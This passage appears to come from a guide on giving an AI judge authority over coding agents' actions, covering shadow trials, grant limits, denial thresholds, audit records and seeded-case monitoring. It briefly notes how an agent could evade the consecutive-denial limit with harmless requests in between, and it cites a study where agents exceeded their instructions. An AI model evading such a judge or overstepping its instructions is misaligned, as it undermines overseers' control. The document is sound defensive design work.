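The cost of a false block depends on how often the agent recovers from it. Suppose a retry costs 10 cents and an interruption costs $10, because the user comes back an hour later to find the agent waiting. If the agent recovers from 4 of every 7 false blocks, each one costs about $4.30 on average. If it never recovers, the average is $10, which makes the judge harder to justify.

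Before giving the judge any power, a team can learn something about how an agent recovers from a denial. It can restore a stored session in a test environment at the first disagreement, send the agent the judge's denial, and let it continue with dummy versions of the company's systems. Running each session several times would show how often the agent finds a safer route, gives up, or looks for a way around the judge. This doesn't work for access requests, because an employee reacts to the denial instead of an agent.

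### Starting with limited authority

The first live stage should be small enough that a mistake does little damage. Agent libOS, the runtime with no "allow" field in its judge's output, has a stage like this. It can issue a grant for a single operation from a fixed list of low-risk ones, such as reading a file or comparing two versions of it. The grant expires quickly, works once, and can't pass to another agent. Before the runtime issues a grant, ordinary code rechecks the request, including the agent's permissions, the current policy, the state of the target and the remaining budget. Like the risk-score limit in Canale's simulation, these checks don't depend on the judge's confidence. As Zhang describes it, the classifier's findings can veto a grant or send the request to a person, but they can't supply a missing permission.

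A company can also assign authority at random, so that for actions on the list, the judge's approvals take effect in half of the sessions and people decide in the other half. The team can then compare delays, overrides and completed work, though missed attacks will still be too rare to compare. If the judge is also allowed to deny actions, the comparison will show how sessions recover after a denial, which the shadow log could not show.

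Anthropic advises most customers of Claude Ship to run it in observe-only mode first, according to ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*. The tool approves routine code changes under a team's written policy and sends riskier ones to a person. A team that starts in observe-only mode should hide the tool's verdicts from the people reviewing the code. Otherwise, it will be running the tool in advisory mode rather than shadow mode.

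The live stage also needs a point at which people take over. The judge in Codex interrupts the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or after ten within the last fifty reviews. According to OpenAI, any result other than a denial resets the first count, so an agent could keep that count low by making a harmless request between attempts, but the second limit would still stop it at the tenth denial. Codex reports timeouts separately from denials and tells the agent that a timeout doesn't prove an action unsafe.

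False blocks will cluster, because an agent that the judge has wrongly blocked tends to try the same task again. Three in a row will therefore happen more often than if false blocks were independent, in which case a false-block rate of 0.4% would produce them about once in 16 million sets of three harmless requests. The company should measure how often the limit stops harmless work, and make sure someone is available when it does. If the judge is unavailable, requests should return to people, as they do in Copilot when its assisted mode is unavailable.

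### Recording who granted the authority

The Security Autonomy Matrix, a framework from August 2026, is a table where security leaders can record how much authority to give an AI. Each row covers one workflow, such as removing phishing messages or isolating infected computers. In each row, the leader sets the AI's autonomy separately for reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting. There are five levels, from lowest to highest: a person does everything, the AI advises, the AI acts after a person approves, the AI acts alone within set limits, and the AI acts alone and people audit it afterwards.

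The row also records the person accountable for the AI's actions, the point at which someone can approve or reverse them, the remaining risk, the events that reopen the decision, and an expiry date. If nobody renews the row by that date, any authority to act without approval lapses, and a person has to approve each action again. This default is useful because people are much more likely to notice extra approval prompts than a judge that has kept its authority for too long.

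In one of the framework's examples, analysts approve every isolation at first. After a quarter of accurate isolations, the AI may isolate up to five workstations per incident when the detection is highly reliable. Two false isolations in a quarter are grounds for removing that authority. These limits are sensible, but a quarter without errors can be weak evidence. If the AI isolated 30 machines without a mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as 10%. The test also counts only false isolations, which people notice because their computers stop working. Nobody will complain about infected machines that the AI failed to isolate, so the row should also include a miss rate from seeded cases.

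A written record also helps because a vendor's update can change who decides. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, recent versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions with the judge deciding by default. Administrators can pin a different mode, and a company running a shadow trial should do so, or the update may remove the human decisions the trial needs.

### Monitoring after the switch

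Once the judge decides most requests, the company has too few human decisions to measure how often the judge agrees with people, and it would have to test any new judge mainly against the old judge's verdicts. The company can keep sending a small random share of requests, perhaps 2%, to people who don't see the judge's verdict. The judge and any possible replacement can then rule on the same requests in shadow mode. People may read these requests more carefully than they did in the original trial because they see fewer of them, so the results aren't directly comparable. For the most dangerous actions in this sample, a denial by the judge should probably still block the action, even if the person approves it.

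OpenAI monitors its judge's approval and rejection rates, the delay it adds, how often users overrule it, and which commands it often flags. These figures can reveal false blocks and outages, but a missed attack looks like any other approval. To look for misses, the team has to continue the blind review on a random sample of approvals.

However, random checks find very little when attacks are rare. If one request in 10,000 is harmful and the judge misses 17% of those, about one approval in 59,000 is harmful. A team that reviewed 300 approvals a month would find one about every sixteen years. The sample can still reveal a sudden large problem, such as an agent that starts leaking data every day, but it can't detect a doubling of the miss rate.

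Seeded cases are better for that. If the team runs 200 fresh ones each month and expects about 34 misses, it could decide in advance that 45 or more misses in a month will return decisions about the affected actions to people. A judge that hadn't changed would fail this test by chance about once in three years, while one whose miss rate had risen to 30% would fail nearly every month. Setting the threshold in advance matters because once the company depends on the judge, people will find plausible reasons to excuse its bad months.

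The company also has to choose whether the threshold applies to the error rate, the number of errors, or both. ITPro quotes Anthropic's claim that, on the Claude Code team, the number of merged code changes more than doubled between June and September while the share later reversed fell by more than 40%. If merges exactly doubled and the share fell by exactly 40%, the number of reversed changes rose by 20%. A threshold based only on the error rate would miss such an increase.

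Any new model, prompt or policy for the judge should go through a shadow run before it takes over, while the old judge still makes the decisions. A change to the agent should also be followed by a shadow run, because the agent may attempt more harmful actions, and the number getting past the judge could rise several times over even if its miss rate stayed the same. Playtech's *O singură propoziție a schimbat comportamentul Claude Code* describes a study of about 7,500 runs of coding agents. Removing one sentence about getting the user's consent raised the share of runs in which Claude Code exceeded its instructions from 0% to 17.1%. Changing the underlying model within the same product shifted that share by up to 15.9 percentage points.

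The company should rehearse taking authority back from the judge. At OpenAI's ratio, people would again face 720 prompts for every 10,000 actions, and a team that has reassigned its reviewers may not be able to handle them. If the team can't, the company will be under pressure to leave a failing judge in charge, so it should decide beforehand which agents it would pause first.
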